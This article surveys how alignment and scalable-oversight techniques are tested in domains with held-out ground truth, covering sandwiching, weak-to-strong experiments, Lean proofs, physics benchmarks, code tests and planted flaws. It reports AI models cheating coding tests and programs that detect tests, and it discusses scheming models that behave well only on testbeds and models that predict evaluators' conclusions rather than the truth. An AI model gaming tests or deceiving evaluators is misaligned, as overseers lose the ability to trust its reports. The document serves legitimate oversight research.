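# Testing alignment techniques in domains where the right answers are known

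## Why alignment techniques are tested where the answers are known

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. An alignment technique is a method for achieving this, usually a way of training a model or checking its work. The most familiar is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce more of what the raters liked. RLHF works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of intricate code. No reviewer could reliably tell whether that code does what the user asked or is safe to run.

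Researchers are developing techniques for that situation, but they have trouble finding out whether any of them works. Scoring a model requires comparing its answers with the correct ones, and nobody has the correct answers for the tasks these techniques are meant for. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call the worst cases hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding what a large set of experiments implies about the safety of an undeployed model. Asking people whether a technique gave good results on such a task doesn't help, because their judgement of the task is itself in doubt.

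Most fields can live with some of this, since later experiments and practical use reveal mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment has no such safe feedback loop, because people may discover a mistake only after a company has released a dangerous system. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe a method for catching AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method were inadequate, no one would know until it failed badly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using methods of this kind in production, so there is no operating record to consult either.

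One remedy is to test the technique in a field where somebody knows the answers. Researchers hide those answers from everyone applying the technique, then use them at the end to score the results. They infer from the score how well the technique will work where no answers are available.

### The vocabulary

The *overseer* is the person or model that judges or labels another model's work, such as a layperson marking a model's proofs right or wrong. *Ground truth* means the correct answers to a task, known independently of the model and the overseer, such as the solutions that the organisers of a mathematics competition have verified. Ground truth becomes a set of *held-out answers* when experimenters use it only for scoring and never train on it or show it to the overseer. A *testbed domain* is a field with ground truth where researchers try out a technique, such as solved problems in mathematics.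 The *target domain* is the field where they mean to use the technique but cannot reliably check answers, such as judging whether an argument for a new model's safety is sound.

Two families of technique come up often. *Scalable oversight* covers methods that help an overseer judge the work of a more capable system. In debate, for example, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers before a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone. Some researchers also use "scalable oversight" for the problem these methods address. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* happens when a strong model trained on a weaker overseer's labels outperforms that overseer. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, and on language tasks GPT-4 typically closed about half the performance gap between the two models. In their explanation, a strong model already has much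 of the relevant knowledge, so the labels only need to draw it out.

Ansh Radhakrishnan, in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), treats both families as approaches to the same problem. Scalable oversight improves the labels, and weak-to-strong generalisation gets more out of poor ones. Researchers can therefore compare them in the same experiment. They would hide the ground truth for some domain, use each technique to raise performance there as much as possible, and see which comes closest to the hidden answers.

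### From sandwiching to string theory

Ajeya Cotra proposed the experiment, called *sandwiching*, in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues later ran the first one, and they set out the design in detail in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, using any tool they like except the experts' help or writing. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

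Bowman and colleagues describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust their approach until they are convinced that the model performs well. The experts check the result only after that, by comparing it with what the model does under expert supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the technique based on the experts' assessment and run the inner loop again. They aim to find a technique that makes the inner loop succeed on the first attempt, because in real use there will be no experts to check the result.

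Cotra's design leaves open how a result about medical advice applies to a task that has no experts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, addressed this in a December 2023 comment on the work of Burns and colleagues. Greenblatt proposed testing a technique on the actual model researchers are worried about, in a domain that has ground truth and is very similar in kind and difficulty to the one that matters. Researchers then have to generalize only from one domain to a similar one, without also generalizing to a more capable model.

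Greenblatt's example uses string theory to test techniques meant for theoretical alignment research. Suppose a company wants a model to propose concepts for alignment, derive their consequences and identify hopeless approaches. Few people could tell a deep result from a plausible error, and no experiment would settle the matter soon. String theory, a branch of theoretical physics, is also abstract, relies on argument and offers few experimental checks, but it has specialists and a body of results they regard as important. In the test, people who are not string theorists apply an alignment technique, such as debate, to try to get the model to produce good string theory. String theorists take no part until the end, when they judge whether the output reproduces important results of the field. If it does, the technique has got sound theoretical work from this model under overseers who could not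 have recognised such work unaided, which is evidence about how it would perform in alignment theory.

In the string theory example, a model trained on the field's literature can reproduce an important result without any help from the technique. Bowkis and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by using completed research that postdates the model's training data, so that the answer exists but the model cannot have memorised it. Their other suggested testbed, tasks that a specialist can check but a layperson cannot, is close to sandwiching.

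String theory is also a very demanding test. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if they split the job into small parts and listened to AI systems debating it. A technique might therefore fail this test and still be useful to overseers who know their subject. If alignment researchers will be the overseers in the target domain, physicists from other specialities are a fairer stand-in for them than members of the public.

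Greenblatt adds a variant that needs no second domain. If developers worry that a model will tamper with the measurements people use to judge it, they can take, say, five redundant measurements of the same outcome in the target domain and hold some back for validation.

### What the inference takes for granted

The step from a testbed score to a forecast about the target rests on several premises. Each can fail while the others hold.

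These tests require the recorded answers to be right. A verified solution to a competition problem is almost certainly right. In string theory, specialists judge which answers are right, and if they share a mistake, a technique that reproduces it gets credit.

The overseer in the test must be no better equipped to judge answers than the overseer in the target domain will be. A judge who partly remembers the relevant theorem, or finds the published paper, contributes knowledge that nobody will have in the target domain, so the score overstates how much the technique helped. The sandwiching rules therefore exclude written expert material as well as experts.

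The model has to behave the same way on the testbed and afterwards. Using the same model keeps its knowledge and skill identical, but if it is scheming, that is, secretly pursuing an aim of its own, it could still behave well on the testbed and badly afterwards. Greenblatt and Radhakrishnan both exclude this case from their claims.

The two domains have to be alike in the respects that determine whether the technique works, and those respects are easy to overlook. The paper behind Canavan and colleagues' post *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examines methods that try to get true answers out of a model using no labels, or labels for easy questions only. Earlier studies had reported good results for these methods. Canavan and colleagues suspected that the test data had made the task too easy: true and false items came in equal numbers,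 every question had a definite answer, and no feature of the text was more salient to the model than truth. They built datasets without these features. In one, the model had to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem while the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In another, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, and most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. The study left out weak-to-strong methods and any that fine-tune the model, so its results don't apply to the whole field. They do show that two sets of questions can look alike to the experimenter and still differ in a way that determines whether a method works.

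Finally, the researchers must not have tuned the technique to the testbed. Anyone who tries forty variants and reports the best has partly selected for luck. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their methods against ground truth many times while improving them, and as a safeguard they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end. Greenblatt's safeguard is cross-validation over domains, which means settling the details of the technique on some testbeds and then scoring it on others that played no part in the choice. The number of domains matters more than the number of questions, because even ten thousand string theory problems give only one observation of how well a technique transfers between fields.

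If all of this holds, the technique should do about as well on the target as on testbeds where it had not been tried before. Greenblatt thinks such tests will probably work well for models that are not scheming, up to the point where systems are moderately more capable than humans and suitable testbeds run short.

### Changing the model or changing the field

Burns and colleagues had handled the same obstacle differently. They kept the task but used a small model in place of the human overseer and a large model in place of the superhuman system. They trained the small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples and trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on the true labels. If a GPT-2-level overseer can get good work out of GPT-4, people may be able to get good work out of a system that exceeds their abilities by as much.

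Weak-to-strong experiments are quick and inexpensive. They need no human participants and work with any pair of models and any task that has an answer key. Researchers still choose them for these reasons. When Anthropic set AI agents to do alignment research in April 2026, it assigned them weak-to-strong supervision because, unlike most alignment research, the outcome can be graded on a held-out test set. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered, from 0 for a student no better than its weak teacher to 1 for a student as good as one trained on true labels.

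The weakness of this approach is that its results have to be extrapolated to cases where the right answers aren't known. Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiment and those cases. First, a future model will probably have a detailed internal representation of how humans judge things, including their errors, and could easily learn to imitate it, whereas GPT-4 had little reason to learn the errors of a small model. Second, GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text written at the level of ability the experiment tried to elicit, and no comparable body of superhuman text exists.

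Greenblatt's proposal avoids extrapolating across capability levels, and Radhakrishnan makes the same point about running sandwiching tests on the exact systems that a developer plans to deploy. The proposal requires extrapolating across subject matter instead. This is arguably better, because people can compare string theory with alignment theory today and debate how they differ, while nobody can inspect a model that does not exist. But researchers can't run the domain test until the model in question exists, and by then little time may remain to invent a better technique. Experiments with small and large models can start years earlier. Researchers can also combine the two approaches, for instance by replacing the non-experts in a string theory test with a weaker language model, but the results are then subject to some of the uncertainty of both.

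### Domain generalisation and difficulty generalisation

Tasks can be sorted into three levels: those people can do themselves, those they can check but not do, and those they cannot even check. Every test with known answers uses tasks from a lower level than the target, so success has to generalise to the higher level. In Carlsmith's example, someone who can grade physics problems of levels 1 and 2 but not level 3 can train a model on level 1, see whether it does well on level 2, and take the result as evidence about level 3. This is difficulty generalisation, while domain generalisation is the step to a different subject at about the same difficulty.

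Radhakrishnan argues that a field where people can check work is not necessarily easier than one where they can't. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be just as hard as AI safety research, but people have put far more work into it and have developed dependable ways of telling good protocols from bad ones. Cryptography also resembles safety research in that its designs have to withstand an intelligent adversary. If there are enough fields like this, a developer can supervise a model with strong feedback on problems as hard as the ones that matter, and rely only on its good behaviour generalising to other fields of similar difficulty. Radhakrishnan thinks this is likely to be easier to achieve than generalisation from easier problems to harder ones (difficulty generalisation), and quite likely enough for most of the work of making the first transformative AI systems safe. Difficulty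 generalisation would become unavoidable at some later point.

Experiments on the upward step give the argument some support. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), researchers sorted questions into ten bands of difficulty, trained a model on one band at a time and tested it on all ten. The gains were largest when the training and test bands were close in difficulty. They shrank as the bands moved apart, and eventually the trained model did worse than it had before training. This happened both from easy to hard and from hard to easy, across several model families and sizes. So a testbed much easier than its target is a poor guide, at least when developers train on it. The study did not compare steps in difficulty with steps between subjects, so it cannot show that the sideways step is easier.

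Radhakrishnan admits to being unfamiliar with cryptography, the field used as an example, and adds in a footnote that the comparison depends on the target domain. Going from cryptography to another part of computer science looks manageable, but going to population ethics might well be harder than going from easy problems to hard ones.

Carlsmith's account suggests that alignment research will involve both kinds of step. Much of the research is ordinary empirical science, which tests predictions by experiment, and good testbeds for it should be plentiful. Some of it is what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, in which people must reason without experiments or proofs to rely on. Carlsmith also counts philosophy, futurism and some political debate as conceptual, and people have a weak record of reaching agreement in these fields. A testbed for conceptual research would have to be a conceptual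 field with known answers, which is close to a contradiction. String theory is an attempt at a compromise because specialists can check its mathematics, but Carlsmith notes that disputes in theoretical physics are harder to resolve when they yield no testable predictions. Results from domains with known answers therefore support stronger inferences about the empirical part of alignment research than about the conceptual part.

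### Testing a technique on the testbed, or training the model there

Researchers can use a testbed in two ways, which are easily confused. The first is to choose a technique. They try debate and other techniques on string theory, see which brings the model closest to the held-out answers, and tune the details. They then apply the best one to alignment theory, where it has to produce its own supervision. The second is to train the model itself on the string theory answers and hope that it will then answer questions about alignment correctly too.

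Training on known answers requires further assumptions, which Bowkis and colleagues break down into three claims. Performance on the training task must reliably indicate performance on the true task, this link must still hold in deployment, and the performance itself must carry over to deployment. They worry more about the link between the two tasks, because developers have ways to handle the move to deployment, such as continuing to train on data from actual use.

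Greenblatt's main objection to training is that a model may learn to predict what humans would conclude after applying all their checks, instead of learning to give the true answer. Even if the model trains on many domains, both policies fit all the data, because a testbed is by definition a domain where human checks arrive at the truth. The policies differ only in the target domain, where the checks fall short and a model that predicts human conclusions would give answers that people find convincing but that may be false. Cross-validation can't detect this problem, because such a model also gets full marks on each new testbed. Greenblatt thinks even a model with no hidden aims might end up predicting human conclusions.

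Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is a model trained on a human engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the data don't determine whether the model will learn to report correctness or to report what the engineer would say, and these differ when code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. They call a model that reports what the evaluator would say an evaluation simulator, and they prove two results. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and a pattern in them is learnable, every model that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided the training method doesn't favor some models over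 others that perform equally well.

The second theorem shows that an outcome is possible but not how likely it is, and both theorems concern idealised, perfectly capable models. They are still relevant to how accurate an answer key has to be. A few wrong entries make a test score slightly less accurate, but if the errors follow a pattern, training on those entries rewards the model for predicting what the people who compiled the key would answer.

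Some experimental evidence suggests that it is hard to separate what is true from what is expected. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) studies probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect whether a statement is true. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, which looks like excellent domain generalisation. The researchers then told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so that a false statement was now the expected one. The probes did poorly on this test and on sycophantic lies, where a model says what the user wants to hear. A probe is much simpler than a trained model, so the parallel is loose, but the probes followed the pattern Greenblatt describes, succeeding across many subjects and failing once the true answer differed from the expected one.

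The same danger exists in principle when researchers only choose a technique. If a model's picture of human opinion is prominent enough, the technique that scores best on the testbeds could be the one that best extracts human opinion. Greenblatt considers this avoidable in practice because choosing a technique involves much less search. Picking one technique out of a few dozen and setting a handful of parameters leaves little room for an unintended solution, whereas training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until they fit the answers. Held-out measurements of the kind Greenblatt suggests for tampering illustrate the difference. They can reveal a model that falsifies the other readings, but once developers train against them, training rewards the model for falsifying them too.

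Greenblatt expects developers to do some training in every domain of interest, on easy cases they are sure they can label, because without it a model may not carry its good behaviour over to that domain at all.

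## Choosing a domain and a source of true answers

To run such a test, researchers need a field with a source of true answers. Candidates range from competition mathematics to research papers published last month, and they differ in how reliable their answers are and how well those answers stay hidden.

### Five criteria

The answers have to be reliable. Random errors in an answer key lower every technique's score by a similar amount, so researchers can still rank techniques against each other. Systematic errors do more damage because they favour any technique that produces the same errors.

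The answers must also be absent from the model's training data. The model can still have background knowledge of the testbed's field, since it will also know the literature of the target domain.

The overseer must neither know the answers nor be able to check them easily. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. Success at overseeing factorisation would therefore be weak evidence that a technique works in a target domain where answers are hard to check.

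The domain must supply enough questions to tell a real effect from luck. If a technique gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error of that score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 25 questions and a score of 50%, the standard error is 10 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. Reliably detecting a five-point difference between two techniques takes roughly 1,600 questions per technique, or fewer if both answer the same questions.

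Finally, the work that produces the answers should resemble the work in the target domain. The most reliable answer keys belong to what Bowkis and colleagues call crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, but the tasks that worry alignment researchers are fuzzy. Most testbeds therefore give up some reliability for resemblance, or the reverse. A later section covers how close the match has to be in difficulty and in kind.

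### Final answers in mathematics and physics

The simplest answer key is a list of numbers or formulas that a program can compare with the model's output. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) has 25 problems, each with a unique closed-form answer. Mathematicians drew them from their own research and routinely took weeks to solve them. Few people can write such problems, so these sets tend to be small.

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes how physicists kept answers of this type hidden in a set of 71 research challenges. More than 50 physicists wrote the challenges, which took an average of more than 40 hours of expert effort each. Many change the conditions of a published result or ask for an intermediate step that the original paper left out, so a web search won't find the answer. Physics calculations often come out at 0, 1/2 or π even when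 the reasoning is wrong, so the contributors made answers harder to guess by asking for quantities such as decimals to several places. When they couldn't avoid a yes-or-no question, they asked several related ones and gave credit only if all the answers were right. The solutions to 70 of the challenges are private, and the grading server accepts only complete sets of answers, so developers can't check their answers one question at a time.

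In September 2025 the best model without tools averaged 5.7% on these challenges. A year later the leading physics benchmarks were close to saturated. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade answers that had been marked wrong, and errors in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the audited cases. The experts repaired some questions by correcting the reference solution or adding an assumption needed to make the answer unique.

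The same thing happened with newly written problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra solved 49 of them when it could search the web. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. After going back to the contributors, they found subtle mistakes in the contributors' solutions. The model's answer was right in each of these cases.

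That makes such problems harder to use as ground truth. If experts recheck a solution only when the model disagrees with it, mistakes that the expert and the model share stay in the answer key, and the key is no longer independent of the model being tested. It is safer to have a second expert solve each problem before any model sees it.

Physics is a good domain for keeping answers from the overseer. Chandra and colleagues expect that a specialist in one problem's area would often not recognise the terminology of another, so physicists can serve as non-experts outside their own speciality. But GPT-6-Astra solved the problems at an average cost of under three dollars each, so an overseer with an internet connection could buy the answer. Blocking access to other models is therefore as important as blocking access to textbooks.

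The resemblance to open-ended research is weaker. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in a physicist's work, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something calculable. Chandra and colleagues report from experience, though they could not quantify it, that current agents lack physicists' taste in problems and are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. This is compatible with a finding by Ansari and colleagues, who set AI agents to work on open problems and saw considerably less progress in physics than in mathematics. A technique that gets a model to calculate correctly may therefore not improve how it chooses questions.

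Open problems have no known answers to leak. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 of them from mathematics and theoretical physics, favouring questions whose proposed solutions people can assess fairly objectively, for example by inspecting the decisive steps of a proof or repeating a key calculation. Such problems are useful for measuring what models can do, but they have a drawback for testing oversight, because without held-out answers the person who scores the result has to do the overseer's job better than the overseer does.

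### What machine-checked proofs change

All these answer keys need a person who can work out or recognise the right answer, but in part of mathematics, software has removed that requirement. Lean, introduced in 2013, is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs as code. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel is the part of the program that verifies every logical step, so it doesn't matter whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote the proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents this as a solution to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on.

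By autumn 2026 AI systems were using Lean for new mathematics. In October OpenAI released 722 papers by one of its models, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) responded that AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems formally and informally.

Sandwiching needs experts who know more than the model, so it stops working once the model overtakes them. Lean removes this limit because researchers can use it to score a model on theorems that no human has proved. They could ask the model for a new theorem and an argument for it in ordinary mathematical prose, have overseers judge the argument with the help of debate, and keep the Lean result hidden until the end. The overseers would then face a system more capable than any human expert, and the experimenters would still know which theorems were true.

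The experimenters still have to know which theorem Lean checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the language, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the attempted statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This mistake is harmless because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made the statement easier than intended would be worse, because Lean would accept a valid proof of it and the answer key would record the wrong theorem as true.

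According to Xena, in about 38 of OpenAI's 290 cases the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is one of the paper's corollaries. An experimenter who marked every paper with working Lean code as correct would have marked this one correct even though the code had not checked its main theorem.

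A Lean expert can usually compare a formal statement with the original by reading it, but some statements depend on a lot of other code. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Running the check can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines, and an outside mathematician's computer ran out of memory before the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. The kernel can also have faults, and Lean has had one bug that affected its soundness.

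Lean has two further limits in oversight experiments. It checks the formal proof but not the prose version, so a true theorem can come with a broken explanation. If overseers are judging the explanation, Lean's result for the theorem is the wrong standard for scoring them. Also, when a model fails to find a Lean proof, the theorem may still be true. To get incorrect items for the overseers to catch, researchers need to formally prove a statement false or put an error into a correct proof.

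Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is worth proving. A technique could score perfectly on machine-checked mathematics while the model produced thousands of correct but pointless results. In alignment research, deciding which results matter is a large part of the difficulty.

### Code with tests

Researchers can easily check whether a program works by running it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who had recently left OpenAI, described an experiment that relied on this in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People judged whether model-written programs were correct, with or without a second model pointing out possible bugs. The experimenters had test cases that showed which programs worked, but they made the judges' task hard by not letting them run the code or write tests.

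Tests can supply thousands of labels, so code provides more of them than any domain that relies on specialists. Code also closely resembles the engineering part of alignment research, much of which is writing software for experiments. But a test only covers behaviour somebody thought to check, so a program can pass every test and still contain a security hole.

Models also exploit this gap. Bowkis and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. If a program detects the test and returns the expected output, the answer key will wrongly list it as a success, and an overseer who rejects it will lose a point. Researchers can reduce the problem by writing extra tests that the model never sees and by having programmers read a sample of the programs that pass.

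### Expert judgement and finished research

We can learn little about fuzzy work, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies, from proofs and tests. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, suggest two proxies with known ground truth for such work.

The first, which they call *relative hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, is sandwiching restricted to tasks where non-experts' judgement is systematically unreliable. Its advantage is that experts can label things no program can grade, such as the quality of a diagnosis or the relevance of an experiment.

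Individual experts are an unreliable source of true answers, though. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked a clinician to mark AI-written answers to difficult medical questions as correct or flawed, and compared the clinician's marks with labels agreed by several clinicians. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the single clinician scored 0.55 and the best model 0.94. Panels do better, but whole fields can be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Leike adds that experts will eventually run out, because no one will know more than the model does.

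The second proxy is research finished after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), where the project's later history provides the answer. Researchers could give a model the notes, code and meeting records from the middle of a completed project and see whether it reaches the same results as the original team. They could also have non-experts work on the problem with AI agents, and compare different ways of organising the team. Finished research includes judgement calls that clean calculations leave out, and finished alignment research is nearly the same as the target domain.

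However, there isn't much of this research. A model released this autumn may have a training cutoff only months in the past, and only some of the work published since then has a clear and trustworthy result. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, for which more finished research is available. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, Joshua Clymer (2025) goes further and proposes withholding everything after 2020 from a model's training, then checking how much of the alignment research of 2020 to 2025 it can rediscover. Both proposals provide more questions, but they test a different model from the one a developer wants to use.

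A published paper also shows only one of many good ways to study a problem. In a 2026 experiment on research planning, seven models saw only the main finding of each AI safety paper and had to propose the follow-up experiments. For one paper, the models together proposed only two of the seven follow-up experiments. Some of their other proposals were reasonable experiments that the paper didn't include, and these received no credit. Finished research works better as an answer key for questions with one right outcome, such as whether an effect disappeared in a control experiment, than for questions about what to do next.

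Researchers can avoid the shortage of finished work by asking about experiments that no one has run yet. The model and overseer predict the outcome before anyone runs the experiment, so neither can have seen the answer. The predictions can also concern alignment directly. Bowkis and colleagues mention predicting the results of honesty evaluations, and they suggest using sets of correlated events to test whether a model can combine evidence that isn't independent. Each answer takes time and laboratory work, however, and the answers are only as good as the experiments. If an honesty evaluation doesn't really measure honesty, a model that predicts its results perfectly may still be poor at identifying which models are honest.

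### Planted flaws

In a talk, Leike proposed a way to get labels without knowing the correct answer. Researchers deliberately introduce a flaw into a model's output, an alteration Leike calls a *tamper*. They may not know how good the original was, but the altered version is most likely worse. Each tamper gives a pair of outputs with a known ranking, and the person who made the change also knows exactly where the flaw is.

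Tampering doesn't require an answer key, so it works even in the target domain. For example, a researcher could insert a bad inference into a safety assessment and see whether the overseers find it. This measures how well overseers catch a particular type of error, but it can't reveal flaws that were already in the original.

Leike stressed that the distribution of tampers matters a lot and that it is difficult to make them natural. OpenAI's bug-finding work shows that a technique can do well on planted flaws while its value on natural ones remains uncertain. People inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had done, and OpenAI trained a model to point out such bugs. After training, the model missed far fewer new planted bugs of the same kind. The experiment with hidden test cases instead used programs that a model had got wrong by itself. Human judges did somewhat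 better on average with the critic's help, but the difference was small enough to be noise.

As a next step, Leike proposes training models to insert flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible. These flaws may be closer to what a deceptive model would produce, though not necessarily closer to the unintentional mistakes of an aligned model.

### Checking whether the model has seen the answers

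Researchers usually check dates first, comparing the model's stated knowledge cutoff with the day the answer first became public. That day may be months before formal publication if there was a preprint, a talk or a code repository. Stated cutoffs are approximate, so a margin of a few months is sensible.

Unpublished answers can leak as well. Chandra and colleagues note that some of their contributors used AI tools while working out solutions, so they can't rule out that some answers reached a developer. Switching off web access doesn't remove the risk either. Without it, GPT-6-Astra still solved 46 of the 50 physics problems, many of which need formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. That is acceptable for a testbed if the models have memorised the methods but not the answers, so a problem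 adapted from a published paper has to differ from it by more than a trivial substitution.

Researchers sometimes ask the model directly whether it recognises the material, but this works badly. In the research-planning experiment, the experimenter showed each model a masked paper and asked whether it recognised the work. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 claimed to recognise one of the four papers, and the experimenter reported both as contaminated. Another researcher objected that this was impossible, because the paper came out in December 2025, after Haiku 4.5's release in October, and Sonnet 4.6's training data ended in May 2025. The result was also strange because larger and newer models had reported no memory of the paper.

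The experimenter accepted the point, suggested that the two models had hallucinated their recognition, and then tested whether models could name a paper's authors from its title alone. No model named any author of the disputed paper. For a different paper, three models named four of the five authors, but those four had written a well-known earlier study on the same subject, so the models could have inferred the names from the topic. A few other matches were chance hits on common surnames such as Li and Wang.

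The critic's method looks better. It gives the model a paper's title and authors and asks for as many details of the content as possible. A model whose training certainly ended before the paper appeared gets the same request, and its score provides a baseline for guessing. Only recall well above that baseline counts as evidence of memorisation. Both researchers ended up doubting that memorisation had affected the results. The episode is still a reason for caution about answer keys drawn from recent papers, because a bad check can miss memorisation as easily as it can falsely detect it.

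### Why a correct verdict is not enough

Most oversight experiments score a yes-or-no judgement of whether a solution is correct. An overseer can get this right for a bad reason, for instance by rejecting a flawed proof because of a step that was fine. Recchia and colleagues argue that such successes may not carry over to harder problems, and that researchers need to know whether overseers found the real flaw.

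The collection contains worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed each solution or recorded where it goes wrong and why. Some fields have enough usable items for real comparisons, including programming with 1,266 and graduate-level science with 382. A model has to classify each solution as correct or flawed, then identify any flaw.

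Being good at detecting flawed solutions doesn't guarantee being good at identifying the flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at saying what the flaw was. The gap between the two abilities was most striking in a set of programming arguments that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. An experiment that scored only verdicts would have counted all of these arguments as successes, but the best model identified the fault in 40% of them, and the human expert baseline was 26%.

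Knowing where the errors are also helps researchers explain why a technique fails. Suppose debate becomes less accurate as questions get harder. The judges may be finding good arguments harder to follow, or the debaters may have begun to win with bad ones. The second is more worrying because training would then reward debaters for misleading the judge. If researchers know where the real errors are, they can check whether the winning debater pointed to one.

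These labels are less certain than a numerical answer. Even when Recchia and colleagues gave a model both the correct and the flawed version of a science solution, the first error it identified matched the expert's only 79% of the time, partly because people can reasonably disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. Many of the flaws are artificial, so they share the weakness of Leike's tampers. A language model graded the answers by judging whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and it may favour certain styles of explanation.

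The table compares four candidate domains on the five criteria.

| Criterion | Mathematics | Theoretical physics | Code | Finished research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable answers | Very high with a Lean proof, if the formal statement is the intended one | Good, but expert solutions contain subtle errors | Good for behaviour the tests cover; models may cheat the tests | Mixed; published results can be wrong, and other good routes earn no credit |
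| Absent from training data | Certain for new theorems; doubtful for famous problems | Good for unpublished problems, though models know the methods | Poor for public exercises; good for newly written tasks | Depends on the cutoff date, which is approximate |
| Out of the overseer's reach | Yes, without Lean or other models | Yes, for physicists from other specialities without other models | Only if overseers can't run the code | Yes, if they haven't read or heard of the result |
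| Enough questions | Many theorems; few research problems with a single final answer | Few; sets of 50 to 71 problems | Thousands | Few for new models, more for older ones |
| Resembles alignment research | Its formal arguments, but not the choice of what to prove | Its long derivations, but not the choice of questions | Its engineering and experiments | Most closely, including judgement calls |

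## Setting up the overseer, the hidden answers and the score

After choosing a testbed domain, researchers have to decide which model to supervise, who oversees it and who may use the known answers. A mistake in any of these decisions can give a good score to a technique that does nothing.

### The steps in order

First, researchers pick a strong model and a weak overseer. The strong model must be clearly better at the task, or there is no performance gap for the technique to recover. The overseer must still beat chance, because random labels contain no information about the task. Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used an overseer with half a billion parameters and a strong model with four billion. This pair met both conditions, and each training run took less than two hours.

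Researchers can also put the overseer at a disadvantage by withholding information or tools. In some debate experiments, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot see. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave a calculator to some of their strong models but not to the judge.

The next step is to split the data into parts that don't overlap and settle who may use the true labels in each part.

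| Part of the data | Purpose | Who may use its true labels |
|---|---|---|
| First training set | Training the weak overseer | The weak overseer |
| Second training set | The overseer labels it, and the strong model trains on those labels | Only the comparison model that sets the ceiling |
| Validation set | Choosing settings and deciding when to stop training | Nobody; researchers use the overseer's labels instead |
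| Test set | The final score | Only the person or program that does the scoring |
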